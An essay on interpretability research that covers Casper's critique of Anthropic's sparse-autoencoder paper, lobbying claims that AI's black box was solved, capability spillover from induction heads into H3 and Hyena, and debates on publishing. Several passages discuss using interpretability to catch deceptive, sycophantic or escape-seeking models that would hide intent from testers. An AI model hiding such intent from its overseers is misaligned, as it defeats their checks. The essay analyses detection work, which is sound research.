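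The contrast with instructions also leaves out how the results compare, which would matter to anyone who wanted to use steering. Telling an ordinary chatbot to bring every conversation round to the Golden Gate Bridge would probably have produced similar jokes without any interpretability research. The demonstration was scientifically interesting because the researchers had found the feature first and could then predict what turning it up would do, which visitors couldn't see from the chatbot's answers alone.

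### Casper's ten predictions

Casper made his accusation in *EIS XIII* (2024), a post in the *Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, which argues broadly that interpretability should give engineers something they can use. He praised Anthropic's paper as "full of brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but said it had underperformed his expectations.

He judged that the paper had fulfilled the first three of his ten predictions and none of the others. The third was that Anthropic would offer a proof of concept for some useful kind of task, and he thought the experiments with safety-related features qualified. The sixth was that Anthropic would find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could, and he thought the paper hadn't come close to that.

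Casper then gave the paper a score. For each prediction that came true, it earned 1 minus the probability he had given it, so an unlikely success would earn nearly a full point and an expected one almost nothing. For each prediction that failed, it lost the probability. The paper therefore collected one point for each of the three successes and lost the probabilities of all ten predictions, which gives

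score = 3 − (sum of the ten probabilities) = −0.74

so the ten probabilities came to 3.74. Casper had expected Anthropic to do between three and four of the things on his list, and it did three.

The result is less disappointing than the negative score suggests. Casper had given more than 50% to every prediction that came true and less than 50% to every one that failed. If he gave 90% to each of the three that came true, they account for 2.7 of the 3.74, which leaves 1.04 for the other seven, or about 15% each. If those seven were independent, the chance that all would fail was 0.85^7, or about 32%, so Casper should have expected a result this poor about one time in three. The score doesn't show that Anthropic did much worse than he had reason to expect, but the pattern of successes and failures does support his complaint, because he correctly predicted that Anthropic would offer demonstrations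 and leave out the competitive tests.

He called the successes "streetlight demos", meaning that Anthropic had looked where looking was easy. The researchers searched through the SAE, found features that were easy to understand, and showed what steering with them did, rather than starting with a fault that an engineer wanted to fix and testing whether the SAE could fix it. With millions of features to choose from, such a search will nearly always turn something up.

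Casper also thought that the paper oversold its results. He compared sentences like "Sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" to a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The modest claim here is that SAEs found many understandable features in the middle of one large model. The random comparison with neurons supports that claim but not a general statement about large models, and a hurried reader could easily take the sentence to mean that the models themselves had become interpretable.

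Critics also complained that Anthropic had left out earlier work on "interpretability illusions", in which the examples that most strongly activate part of a network suggest a neat but wrong meaning. Anthropic's method also begins with the strongest examples, so it runs the same risk. Templeton and colleagues reduced this risk by rating weaker activations and by steering, but they did this carefully for only a few features.

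Casper said that peer review normally catches problems like these and that Anthropic doesn't take part in it. Other researchers can't fully make up for the lack of peer review, because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary. Templeton and colleagues withheld the model's size and left the units off some of their graphs, for safety and competitive reasons. But they published an interactive collection of features, which let outsiders inspect individual examples.

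The publicity angered him most. Each time Anthropic released interpretability research, he wrote, the company and its employees put out a stream of posts that all said the progress was groundbreaking and some work remained. He thought that Anthropic had orchestrated the article in the *New York Times*, though he granted that the article included useful criticism. Research journals often give reporters early copies of papers, so coordination with a newspaper isn't unusual. He ended by wondering whether practical safety work explained the team's agenda better than safety-washing "to score points in social media, news, and government".

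### The replies

One reader thought the criticism was too strong, because nobody had known whether the method would scale and finding out had some value in itself. Larger models might have been harder to interpret, because their activations are bigger and training an SAE on them needs special optimisation, or easier, because they have more room and may need to pack fewer concepts together. The reader pointed out that independent researchers could run some of the experiments Casper wanted, but "they can't run the scaling experiment", since only Anthropic had access to the activations of its own commercial model.

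This is the best defence of the paper, and it suggests a sensible division of labour in which the company does what only it can do and universities compare methods on smaller models that anyone can download. But it doesn't explain why Anthropic couldn't have added a comparison with a simple method on Sonnet, which only the company could run. The same reader said he would side more with Casper if Anthropic made no significant progress on such tests within a year.

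He also argued that some eye-catching results were important for building excitement about interpretability. This argument treats publicity as useful to a field that needs recruits. Another commenter, who agreed with much of Casper's post, would have preferred less excitement about this style of research. He said people already overrated it, which is especially harmful in a field that is supposed to detect subtle and dangerous failures.

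The same commenter explained why he thought the method was far from that goal. Members of Anthropic's team had often described a plan called enumerative safety, in which researchers would list everything a model represents and check that none of it is dangerous. This requires a nearly complete list, but the method had found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs. An inspector who found no feature for plotting against the developer therefore couldn't conclude that the model had no such concept.

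Another technical objection came from someone who had looked through the published examples of a feature for advanced AI escaping human control. He hoped the feature would activate strongly on passages about that subject and weakly on passages that only touched on it. But at least one highly relevant passage, about machines destroying all technology but their own, was among the weakest activations. He admitted picking the example himself. If it is typical, the feature would make a poor alarm, because any threshold above zero would miss cases that matter. Templeton and colleagues had suggested rounding weak activations down to zero to make features more specific, which would discard such cases.

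Most of the argument about practical value concerned steering. One commenter asked Casper why the steering experiments didn't count, since they might let developers correct behaviours that ordinary training with human feedback doesn't. Casper answered that they counted as proofs of concept, which was why he had marked his third prediction as fulfilled. He thought that to show more, Anthropic should have used the SAE to make changes that someone else had chosen in advance, and compared the results with those of other methods, such as further training or careful selection of training data.

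Casper conceded that a fair comparison would be difficult, because an SAE needs a great deal of computing power before anyone can use it, whereas further training needs some for each change. For one change, the SAE would almost certainly use more computing power than further training, but for thousands it might use less. He still thought Anthropic should have included the comparison. Another commenter similarly complained that the paper showed a feature for sycophancy, but Anthropic had not checked whether turning it down improved the model's scores on existing sycophancy tests.

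Some readers thought that Casper had overlooked how openly Anthropic stated the limits of its work. In the *New York Times* article, Chris Olah mentioned "lots of other challenges" before saying that "the thing that seemed scariest no longer seems like a roadblock". The paper's evaluation section says it is "unclear" whether the method captures what the researchers really care about. Casper agreed that Olah and his colleagues had described the remaining work well, but he still thought that broad sentences like those he had quoted contributed to misconceptions among the public and officials.

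### The claim that the black box was open

Casper's most serious example of such a misconception was Andreessen Horowitz's assurance to the House of Lords that the black-box problem was solved. He wrote that the way Anthropic presented its research seemed to have led to the claim. The firm made the claim in at least three places, all connected with its campaign against new AI rules.

The earliest was a letter to President Biden, in which the firm and its allies objected to his executive order on AI. McNamara (2023), an engineer who had signed the letter, called it recent on 3 November 2023 in *Open Source AI*. On 6 December, Martin Casado, a partner at the firm, submitted a statement to a US Senate forum. According to the *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), advocates of safety guidelines often complain that nobody can explain a model's reasoning, but "recent advances by the AI industry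 have now solved this problem". The third place was Andreessen Horowitz's *written evidence on Large Language Models*, submitted to the Lords committee.

The evidence to the Lords repeats much of Casado's statement, with the United Kingdom in place of the United States. The substitution was careless, and one passage in the British version still opens with the claim that "America's AI leadership is crucial". People who reuse a lobbying text this way probably don't check its one sentence about interpretability against the research each time.

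The sentence also supported Casado's case that lawmakers should leave open-source AI alone. He argued that openness makes software safe because thousands of people can read every line and find the flaws. This works for ordinary programs, but people can download a language model's weights without being able to tell what they do. Unless the black-box problem was solved, publishing a model wouldn't let outsiders inspect it in the way his argument assumed.

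Prominent signatories of the letter to Biden included Amjad Masad of the programming-tools company Replit, Arthur Mensch of the French AI company Mistral, and Tobi Lütke of Shopify, according to the Press Herald. *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book about the dangers of AI, adds Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and about a dozen others. The website's makers strongly disagree with Andreessen Horowitz about regulation, but nobody seems to dispute their account of what happened next.

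Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter. He called the claim "clearly incorrect" and added that he didn't care much about that issue. Casado also acknowledged, when pressed, that it wasn't true. In *AI #46*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the British episode by writing that "you can just lie to the House of Lords". *If Anyone Builds It* found no sign that the firm or any signatory had contacted the two governments to correct the record.

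Several readers of Casper's post objected to his blaming Anthropic for this. One called the criticism unfair because the company had never described interpretability as solved, and said the error was the firm's. A blunter reply in the same thread was that the firm was lying to major governments, not that Anthropic's hype had misled it. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, also held the firm responsible. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes him saying that almost any machine-learning researcher should have known the claim was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation".

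Casper replied that these points were basically fair. He still wanted to know where the misconception had come from, and expected that sentences like the one about interpretable features for large models had contributed. Someone else suggested that researchers might have a duty to write defensively, to hinder people with an interest in distorting their work, though he recognised that this would be a nuisance and might not be worth it.

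The May 2024 paper and Golden Gate Claude came months after all the 2023 statements, so they can't have misled the firm into making them. Anthropic's earlier paper on the one-layer model came out only a few weeks before the letter to Biden, and Anthropic's publicity for it could have reached Casado or whoever wrote the sentence. But the firm named no research, and a result about a tiny model could not have persuaded a careful reader that anyone understood GPT-4. Casper's causal claim is therefore possible but unsupported.

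### Whether Anthropic met Casper's standard

Casper had set Anthropic a demanding but clear standard, which was to choose a practical task before looking at the features, carry it out with an SAE, and show that the SAE did at least as well as existing methods.

Part of this was soon possible outside Anthropic. In 2024 many chatbots gave the wrong answer when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was larger. Transluce, an independent research laboratory, had built a tool that recorded what kinds of text activated each part of Llama 3.1, a small Meta model that anyone could download. It had also trained another model to summarise the results in English. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how Transluce's researchers found that activations linked to the September 11 attacks, dates and Bible verses were present when the model answered wrongly. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers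 suppressed these activations, the model answered correctly.

In this case the fault was known before the search began, so the streetlight objection has much less force than it had against the Golden Gate Bridge example. The demonstration still lacked a baseline. Training the model on a few hundred sums might have corrected the same error, perhaps more reliably. The fix for one question may also have damaged the model's answers to questions about dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the website, applauded the demonstration but pointed out that the same fault would have been trivial to fix in a five-line program.

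In October 2024 Casper called the next part of his series *Is mechanistic interpretability about to be practically useful?* The title suggests that usefulness might arrive soon, so he presumably thought Anthropic had not yet met the standard five months after the paper. Sharkey and colleagues judged the whole field no more favorably in 2025. Researchers have since tested SAEs against simpler methods, and Anthropic has begun to report interpretability findings in its system cards. These tests and findings are better evidence of practical value than anything the company published in May 2024.

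## Induction heads and the fear of speeding up capabilities

Casper complained that Anthropic's interpretability research wasn't useful enough. Other people who worried about AI safety feared that it was useful to engineers trying to build more powerful models. They were worried about capability spillover, which is when safety research also makes AI systems more powerful or cheaper to build. Their main example was the induction head, a mechanism that Anthropic examined in a long study published in March 2022. By the end of that year, university researchers had drawn on this work to design a new kind of language model.

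### How an induction head works

Most language models are transformers, a design whose main component is attention. For each token, an attention head scores how relevant every earlier token is and copies information forward from the highest-scoring ones. A large model has many heads, and training determines what each responds to.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", which most readers would continue with "sat". Two heads in different layers of a model can together predict this word. The earlier head copies to each token information about the token before it, so "sat" carries the information that it followed "cat". *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) describes this step as chunking two neighbouring tokens into one. The later head, called the induction head, compares the current token, the second "cat",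 with this added information. The best match is "sat", so the induction head makes the model more likely to write "sat" next.

Olsson and colleagues write the rule as [A][B] … [A] → [B]. It works whatever A and B are, so a model can apply it to a surname or product code that never occurred in its training text. To find induction heads, the researchers gave models a string of random tokens and then repeated it. Knowledge of English doesn't help predict random tokens, so a head that makes the right token more likely must be using the repetition.

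Olsson and colleagues also proposed that induction heads, including looser versions that match similar tokens as well as identical ones, account for most *in-context learning* in large models. By this they mean that a model's predictions improve as it gets further into a text. The same ability lets a user show a chatbot a few examples of a task and have it continue the pattern. A developer can then offer one model for many jobs without retraining it, which they call a notable change to the basic economics of training.

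To test the proposal, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and switched off heads more than 50,000 times. Models with more than one layer went through a short period early in training when induction heads formed and in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed a model's design so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement changed to match. Switching the heads off in small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models the evidence was mainly correlational, and the researchers described their overall case as preliminary and indirect.

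Later researchers have sometimes dropped these qualifications. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) credits Olsson and colleagues with showing that removing the heads eliminates most in-context learning, which they had shown only for small models. It also cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers removed heads from a model one after another, starting with those that scored lowest for copying. The model's ability to copy fell almost linearly from the start, which suggests that nearly all heads do some copying, not just a few specialized ones.

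### The puzzles behind Hungry Hungry Hippos

Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so a text 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as many comparisons. A *state-space model* avoids this by keeping a fixed-size summary of the text so far and updating it with each new token, so its computation grows only a little faster than the length of the text. But in 2022 such models predicted text worse than transformers did. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues, who worked at Stanford and the University at Buffalo rather than at an AI company, tried to find out why.

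Fu and colleagues tested tiny two-layer models on two tasks. In the induction head task, a special marker appears within a string of letters and again at the end, and the model must give the letter that followed it the first time. In associative recall, the string pairs letters with numbers, as in "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", where the answer is 2 because 2 followed the first "a". Existing state-space models did badly on both tasks. The researchers concluded that these models couldn't reliably remember what had followed a particular token, or compare tokens that were far apart.

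They then designed a layer, H3, to supply both abilities. For a single unit, the calculation is

output = Q × memory(shift(K) × V)

where K, Q and V are numbers that the layer computes from each token, "shift" moves K one place along the text, and "memory" adds up everything so far. The table follows one unit that handles the letter "a". It simplifies a construction in the paper, which has a separate unit for each letter.

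| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K: is this an "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| K after the shift | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| V: the number, if any | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Memory of shifted K × V | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Q: is this an "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

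The shift has the same function as the earlier head in Anthropic's account, since it marks the token that came after an "a". Multiplying by Q then retrieves the stored number when "a" appears again. H3 does this without comparing every pair of tokens.

Fu and colleagues measured the two-layer models' accuracy on the puzzles. They also trained twelve-layer models with about 125 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on web text and measured their perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model has left for the next word, so lower is better.

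| Design | Induction head task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – |
| S4D (a state-space model) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (a rival) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

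H3 contains S4D as a component, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of the parts H3 adds. With them, H3 solved both puzzles and closed about nine-tenths of the gap between S4D and the transformer on real text.

But the puzzles only partly predicted performance on web text. Gated State Spaces did worse than S4D on both puzzles but better there. When Fu and colleagues put two ordinary attention layers into each model, H3's lead over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3 points to 0.2. Attention can do the recall by itself, so a model with some attention presumably gains less from a layer that imitates it. The models that Fu and colleagues scaled up to 2.7 billion parameters, which beat transformers of the same size, also had two attention layers.

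### What the designers credited

Fu and colleagues write that research on the mechanisms inside transformers "informed the design of H3 and our selection of synthetic languages", meaning the puzzles. They cite Anthropic's work for the idea that such tasks underlie in-context learning. But they trace associative recall to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and others. They also name linear attention, an approximation of attention that needs less computation, as an inspiration for the layer, and compare the layer's multiplications to the gates in much older networks.

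The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. As evidence, it quotes a passage in which Fu and colleagues credit Anthropic's construction for their sketch of a two-layer model that solves associative recall. But that sketch explains how ordinary attention solves that task, and H3 solves it differently. Fu and colleagues' remark about the design of H3 is better evidence for the post's claim.

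*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) relied more heavily on interpretability. The team was mostly at Stanford and included several of H3's designers. They cited Olsson and colleagues among the evidence that language models use only a small part of what attention can compute, which was their reason to look for a replacement that needed less computation. They called their puzzles "mechanistic design" benchmarks, added others such as counting and arithmetic, and made them harder with longer strings and more symbols.

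Hyena generalises H3 by allowing any number of alternating memory and multiplication steps. A small network generates the filter that controls what each memory step retains. Poli and colleagues compared six kinds of filter on associative recall and found that theirs worked best with long strings and large vocabularies. With strings of 131,000 tokens, Hyena got 97.2% right and H3 only 0.6%, while the transformers ran out of memory. Designs that did better on the puzzles as a whole also did better on real text. If this holds generally, interpretability research has given engineers a cheap way to test designs before an expensive training run.

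The gains on real text were smaller. At 355 million parameters, Hyena had a perplexity of 9.2, against 9.1 for a transformer, and used about 18% fewer operations in training (Poli and colleagues round this to 20%). It was about 100 times faster than a highly optimised form of attention on inputs of 64,000 tokens, but slower on inputs of up to at least 4,000 tokens because it used the chips less efficiently.

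*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* also quotes the Hyena paper as saying that the work "would not have been possible without" several sources of help, including mechanistic research on transformers. The acknowledgements in the paper's April 2023 draft contain no such line. Even if Hyena's designers wrote it elsewhere, such thanks are a poor measure of whether the help was necessary, because researchers thank many people they could have managed without.

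### Would these designs have appeared anyway?

Most of what Fu and colleagues used existed before Anthropic published anything on induction heads, including state-space models, multiplicative gates, linear attention and the associative recall task. S4D scored 86% on associative recall but only 35.6% on the induction head task, where Gated State Spaces did little better than chance. Both tasks exposed the same weakness, but the induction head task made it hard to miss. Anthropic's work therefore probably saved the designers some time in working out what was wrong. It seems less likely that the problem would otherwise have gone unnoticed, since several groups were already trying to close the gap with transformers.

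The designs didn't last long. According to *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of state-space models, H3 was the first to close most of the gap with attention, but a different approach replaced its construction a year later. Mamba, the best-known model of the newer kind, lets the current token determine what the memory keeps. The survey also traces the low-level code that makes Mamba fast to FlashConv, a program Fu and colleagues wrote to run H3 efficiently. FlashConv didn't draw on interpretability research, and it may be H3's most lasting contribution. The puzzles also remained in use, since Mamba's designers tested their model on an induction head task.

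By 2025, companies including Nvidia and AI21 Labs had released language models that mix Mamba layers with a few attention layers, much as Fu and colleagues had mixed H3 with attention. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use anything descended from H3. It's reasonable to say that interpretability contributed to a line of research that some companies now use, but a stretch to say that it caused that research.

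Lawrence Chan, a safety researcher who replied to the case study, took a similar view at the time. He wrote that the designers of earlier AI methods had also credited interpretability, but that as far as he knew no advance of this kind had reached the best models or survived scaling up. He mentioned the "bitter lesson", a common observation in AI research that methods using more computation tend to overtake those with more built-in structure. He didn't find this wholly reassuring, because so few advances last that we learn little from each failure, and a single success could have a very large effect.

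### The argument over publishing

Chan had already written about this with Marius Hobbhahn, partly because H3 had alarmed safety researchers on Twitter. In their 2023 post, they described several ways interpretability could speed up capabilities. It might lead directly to a better design, although they knew of no case where trying to make a network more interpretable had also made it more efficient. It might give other researchers ideas, as induction heads had done for two recent papers whose authors confirmed the influence. Or it might speed up ordinary development, since engineers who can check whether a model has learned a concept can correct its training sooner.

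They suspected that the more useful an interpretability result is for safety, the more useful it is for capabilities. If so, the lack of spillover so far might mean only that the methods were still too weak to do much. Because nobody can withdraw an idea once it is on the internet, they advised researchers to show work with high capabilities potential to a few trusted people first. They advised publishing the rest widely, and their reasons for publishing included criticism from outsiders and the chance to attract academics to the field.

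Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought publishing almost all interpretability research was straightforwardly good and that safety researchers had many bigger things to worry about. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind cared more about which projects researchers choose. He wanted a large field that valued understanding over higher scores, and thought "do no harm" was an unrealistic standard for it. He also noticed that newcomers worried about speeding up capabilities far more than their first projects could justify.

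Casper pointed out that techniques which make networks easier to interpret usually make them perform worse, which would limit the spillover. He added that if work is too dangerous to publish, it may be better not to do it. This rule is stricter than Hobbhahn and Chan's, and a company may find it hard to follow because researchers often can't tell what they will find until they finish a project.

Lucius Bushnaq, another safety researcher, doubted that the past was a good guide. He thought that catching deception would require understanding language models well enough to write one by hand, without training, that was about as good as GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. He expected anyone with that much insight to be able to build far more capable systems, since engineers had found current designs largely by guesswork. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, favoured a large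 interpretability community that shared its findings only among its members and promised not to use them to advance capabilities.

Nicholas Kross tried to sort dangerous interpretability projects from safe ones in an essay for a competition run by the funder Open Philanthropy. He considered a project dangerous if it showed what a model was computing without providing a reliable way to change it, or if it made powerful models cheaper to train. He considered it less dangerous if it helped people steer a model. By this rule, the work on induction heads would be dangerous, since Anthropic explained a mechanism without providing a new way to control it. But the rule seems to underestimate the risk of steering research, because customers pay for models that follow instructions. Better steering could make a product more valuable and encourage companies to use it more widely.

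Kross also imagined a laboratory that did only interpretability research and never released its results. If it trained its own large models, he thought it would still advance capabilities. If it shared its findings only with the leading AI companies, they would probably use them to improve their models without making them easier to control. If it published instead, every other developer could do the same. If it kept everything to itself, nobody could use its work for safety. But when he looked for real-world signs of these dangers, he mostly found that developers ignored interpretability or got little from it, which could equally mean that the field is harmless or that it is immature.

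A commenter on the case study argued more generally that any advance in interpretability can serve safety or capabilities, and that most will serve capabilities because that work is easier and has more people doing it. The reply was that one more way to make models more capable adds little if many already exist, while a single workable safety method could be very valuable if there are hardly any. Judging whether publishing an idea does harm would therefore require knowing how much each group lacks ideas, as well as how many people are ready to use them. Nobody in the thread claimed to have measured how much either group lacked ideas.

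### Segerie's critique

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie published the most sweeping attack on the field in 2023, arguing that interpretability research might be harmful overall. He doubted almost all the benefits that researchers expected from it. He dismissed the study of induction heads as progress towards reverse-engineering "regex", the simple pattern-matching that programmers use to search text. He particularly criticised Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's interpretability work because he didn't see how it reduced risks more than other things they could do. One of his main worries was that the research strengthened the idea that companies must build dangerous AI systems and then make them safe, when he thought it would be better not to build them.

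This differs from the worry about H3 because, on Segerie's account, a company could do harm by making the whole enterprise seem responsible, even if it published nothing that helped anyone build a better model. His objection is closer to the accusation of safety-washing, but it doesn't assume that anyone is acting in bad faith.

Ngo strongly disagreed. He thought Segerie was asking for a justification that basic science can rarely give, and compared this to asking Galileo for the practical uses of astronomy. He believed that safety by design comes from understanding what happens inside neural networks, so interpretability is part of the alternative Segerie wanted. Segerie answered that this argument would excuse any research programme from showing that it was promising. Both have a point. Researchers can't predict their discoveries, but funders still need some basis for deciding how many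 people should work in a field, and Segerie's complaint was partly about how many newcomers chose interpretability over other safety work and governance.

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, agreed that catching deception with interpretability is hard but thought other methods were harder still. He also expected good safety tests to require some understanding of a model's internals. A Google DeepMind researcher described the company's interpretability work as mainly a bet on new tools that future alignment techniques could use. Both worked for companies that Segerie was criticising, or may have been, but readers can assess their arguments without trusting them. Another reader thought Segerie had understated the importance of induction heads, because applying a rule to anything that fits the pattern is close to the heart of logic.

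In a later review, Segerie withdrew some of his claims. He had come to think interpretability was more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and methods for finding and steering directions in a model's activations, but he still believed the safety community had its priorities wrong. Greater feasibility doesn't answer the fear that the research will speed up capabilities. If Hobbhahn and Chan were right that usefulness for safety and usefulness for capabilities rise together, it should make that fear greater.

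### Attention sinks

Christopher Potts, a linguist at Stanford, gives a different example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* and counts it in the field's favour. He says long study of attention has led to "numerous fundamental improvements", and mentions work on attention sinks. A sink arises because a head's relevance scores for a token must add up to 1, so the head has to put its weight somewhere even when there is nothing useful to copy. In many models, much of that weight goes to the first token, whatever that token is.

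One remedy is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the head's output, so a head with nothing to add can output almost nothing. Alibaba's Qwen team reported in 2025 that a simple gate improved its models and largely removed the sinks. Within months, Alibaba used gated attention in Qwen3-Next, a model it released the same year. That quick adoption by a large company makes this a stronger case than H3 in one respect.

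It is no clearer in this case what would have happened without the interpretability research, though. The Qwen team found its gate by comparing many variants, and engineers had used gates in networks for decades, so trial and error might have led to the same design even if nobody had studied sinks. The analysis may have served mainly to explain why the gate worked. Potts also defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis guided by intuition. That definition would cover the work of most engineers who look inside a model to fix it, and few critics of mechanistic interpretability had that kind of work in mind.

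### Who gains from a published finding

Whether induction-head research did harm is a separate question from whether it gives a company a reason to fund interpretability. Suppose a finding costs $20 million to make and saves ten developers, including the company that paid for it, $10 million each in computing. Someone worried about the pace of AI would count all $100 million in savings, while the company would count only its own $10 million and conclude that it had lost money. Anthropic was roughly in this position with induction heads, whatever the real sums. It paid for the research, Stanford researchers used it with some computing power from another company, Together Computer, and Anthropic's competitors could read the result.

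Spillover from published research can therefore be a good reason to fear harm even if it doesn't explain why a company pays for the research, as the commenter who denied any major counterfactual contribution to capabilities had argued. If the developer in the example instead kept its finding secret, it would still save only $10 million, but its nine competitors would save nothing. The advantage over them might be worth more than the other $10 million it had spent. As interpretability becomes more commercially valuable, companies have more reason to pay for it and less reason to publish it.

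The advice to publish less for the sake of safety has the same effect. A safety researcher at an AI company who keeps a risky finding from rivals may leave it available to colleagues who train the company's next model. Soares's proposal avoids this only if everyone keeps the promise not to use the findings, and outsiders can't check whether they do. A company that withheld interpretability results while publishing its other safety research might therefore be protecting a product or following Hobbhahn and Chan's advice. Its staff could show which by disclosing whether the teams that train its models can see the unpublished results.

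## Anthropic's commercial case for interpretability

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage. He also used the essay to make a safety argument, recruit people and make requests of governments. He aimed each of these at different readers, and Anthropic stood to gain something different from each.

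### What Amodei wanted, and from whom

Amodei's safety argument starts from the limits of testing. Developers can question a model and observe its behavior, but a deceptive model would hide exactly what they are looking for. He compares this to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He wants a "brain scan" that would reveal a tendency to lie or seek power regardless of the model's answers. In a footnote, he adds that developers should be very hesitant to train a production model on the scan's results, because the scan would then stop being an independent check. Following this advice means giving up some ways of using the research to improve a product, so this part of the essay is hard to read as salesmanship.

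Amodei says that businesses keep AI out of some high-stakes financial and safety-critical work because nobody can put firm limits on its mistakes. He calls the opacity of models "literally a legal blocker" in some cases, such as mortgage assessments. Anthropic, he says, will therefore try to apply interpretability commercially, especially in industries that value explanations highly. He names no product or customer and doesn't estimate how much this might be worth.

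In a public interview shortly before the essay came out, published as the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, Amodei had described the same research as a sacrifice. The interviewer said a cynic would call Anthropic's talk of a mission marketing, and asked for examples of how the mission affected its products and strategy. Amodei's first example was interpretability. He said it had had "no commercial value" for about the first four years, and that some was only now appearing "a little bit in the distance". Anthropic had still kept a team on it and published all its work, he said, because he considered understanding these models a public good.

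The two statements are compatible, since one was about the past and the other about the future. But the interview shows that interpretability was already useful to Anthropic's reputation. The research was good evidence of the company's sincerity because it earned no money, and it becomes weaker evidence as the company finds ways to sell it.

Even in Anthropic's early years, interpretability research had "no commercial value" only in the sense that it brought in no sales. According to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*, Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021, almost two years before it released Claude, with the stated purpose of building AI systems that people could better understand and control. That purpose covers more than interpretability, and the investors may have had other reasons to invest. Still, understandable AI was part of what Anthropic promised them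 before it had a product to sell.

Amodei also uses the essay to recruit. He calls this an ideal time to join the field, makes a special appeal to neuroscientists, and mentions open positions on Anthropic's team. Strad, a recent graduate and potential recruit writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the essay "very persuasive" and reported that a recorded discussion among Anthropic's interpretability researchers had revived his interest in the subject. He recommended more such publicity, partly because public interest might lead companies to invest in interpretability for public relations. This is one anecdote, but it illustrates how publicity can lead to recruits, which people arguing about the rocket analogy could only guess at.

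Amodei wanted governments to pass a law requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring companies to use interpretability because, he argued, nobody yet knew what such a law should ask for. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. He thought this could give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they might use part of it to get interpretability ready before building the most powerful systems.

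All of this suited Anthropic. It already published a safety policy, so a disclosure law would have required little more of it while exposing less careful rivals, and export controls hold back its Chinese competitors. Amodei is open about having already favoured the controls, and calls all these measures good ideas in their own right. Interpretability gave him one more argument for them. His objection to a mandate, however convenient, was also reasonable in 2025, because the test a law would have required didn't exist.

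The plan to use the lead is less convincing, because Amodei says in another footnote that he is "quite skeptical" that even companies within democratic countries would slow down to address a risk, given how much money is at stake. He thinks they just might if they had compelling evidence of danger, and that interpretability is the most likely source of that evidence. A lead over China would therefore give interpretability more time only if companies agreed to use it that way, and they would probably agree only after interpretability had already found something alarming.

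### What a lender owes a rejected applicant

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the rule that implements it, Regulation B, require a lender to give a rejected applicant the specific, principal reasons for the rejection, or explain how to obtain them. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed its internal standards or scored too low. Under the official commentary on the rule, the reasons must be factors the lender really considered, and a list of more than four is unlikely to help. The lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" is enough.

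This duty is narrower than the word "explainable" suggests. The rule allows complicated models and doesn't require anyone to trace a computation, but the reasons given must be true. That is a problem for lenders using language models. If a lender asks a model why it rejected an applicant, the model will produce a sensible explanation that may have little to do with what caused its decision.

Suppose a lender has a model read and score each application, and approves those that score 0 or more. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to find the active features and work out how much each one raised or lowered the score. One applicant gets −8. The commentary describes one method of choosing reasons for ordinary scoring systems, which compares the applicant with people who only just passed and reports the factors on which the applicant fell furthest behind. The table applies this method to the features.

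| Researchers' label for the feature | Effect on this applicant's score | Average effect for people who just passed | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large loan for the income | −6 | −5 | 1 |
| Missed payments | −4 | −1 | 3 |
| Interrupted employment | −3 | −1 | 2 |
| Steady savings | +6 | +5 | −1 (ahead) |
| Complete paperwork | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| Everything the features miss | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | −8 | 0 | 8 |

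The size of the loan lowered the score most, but successful applicants also have large loans. The lender should therefore list missed payments first, then interrupted employment, then the size of the loan. A letter giving those reasons would look just like the ones lenders already send.

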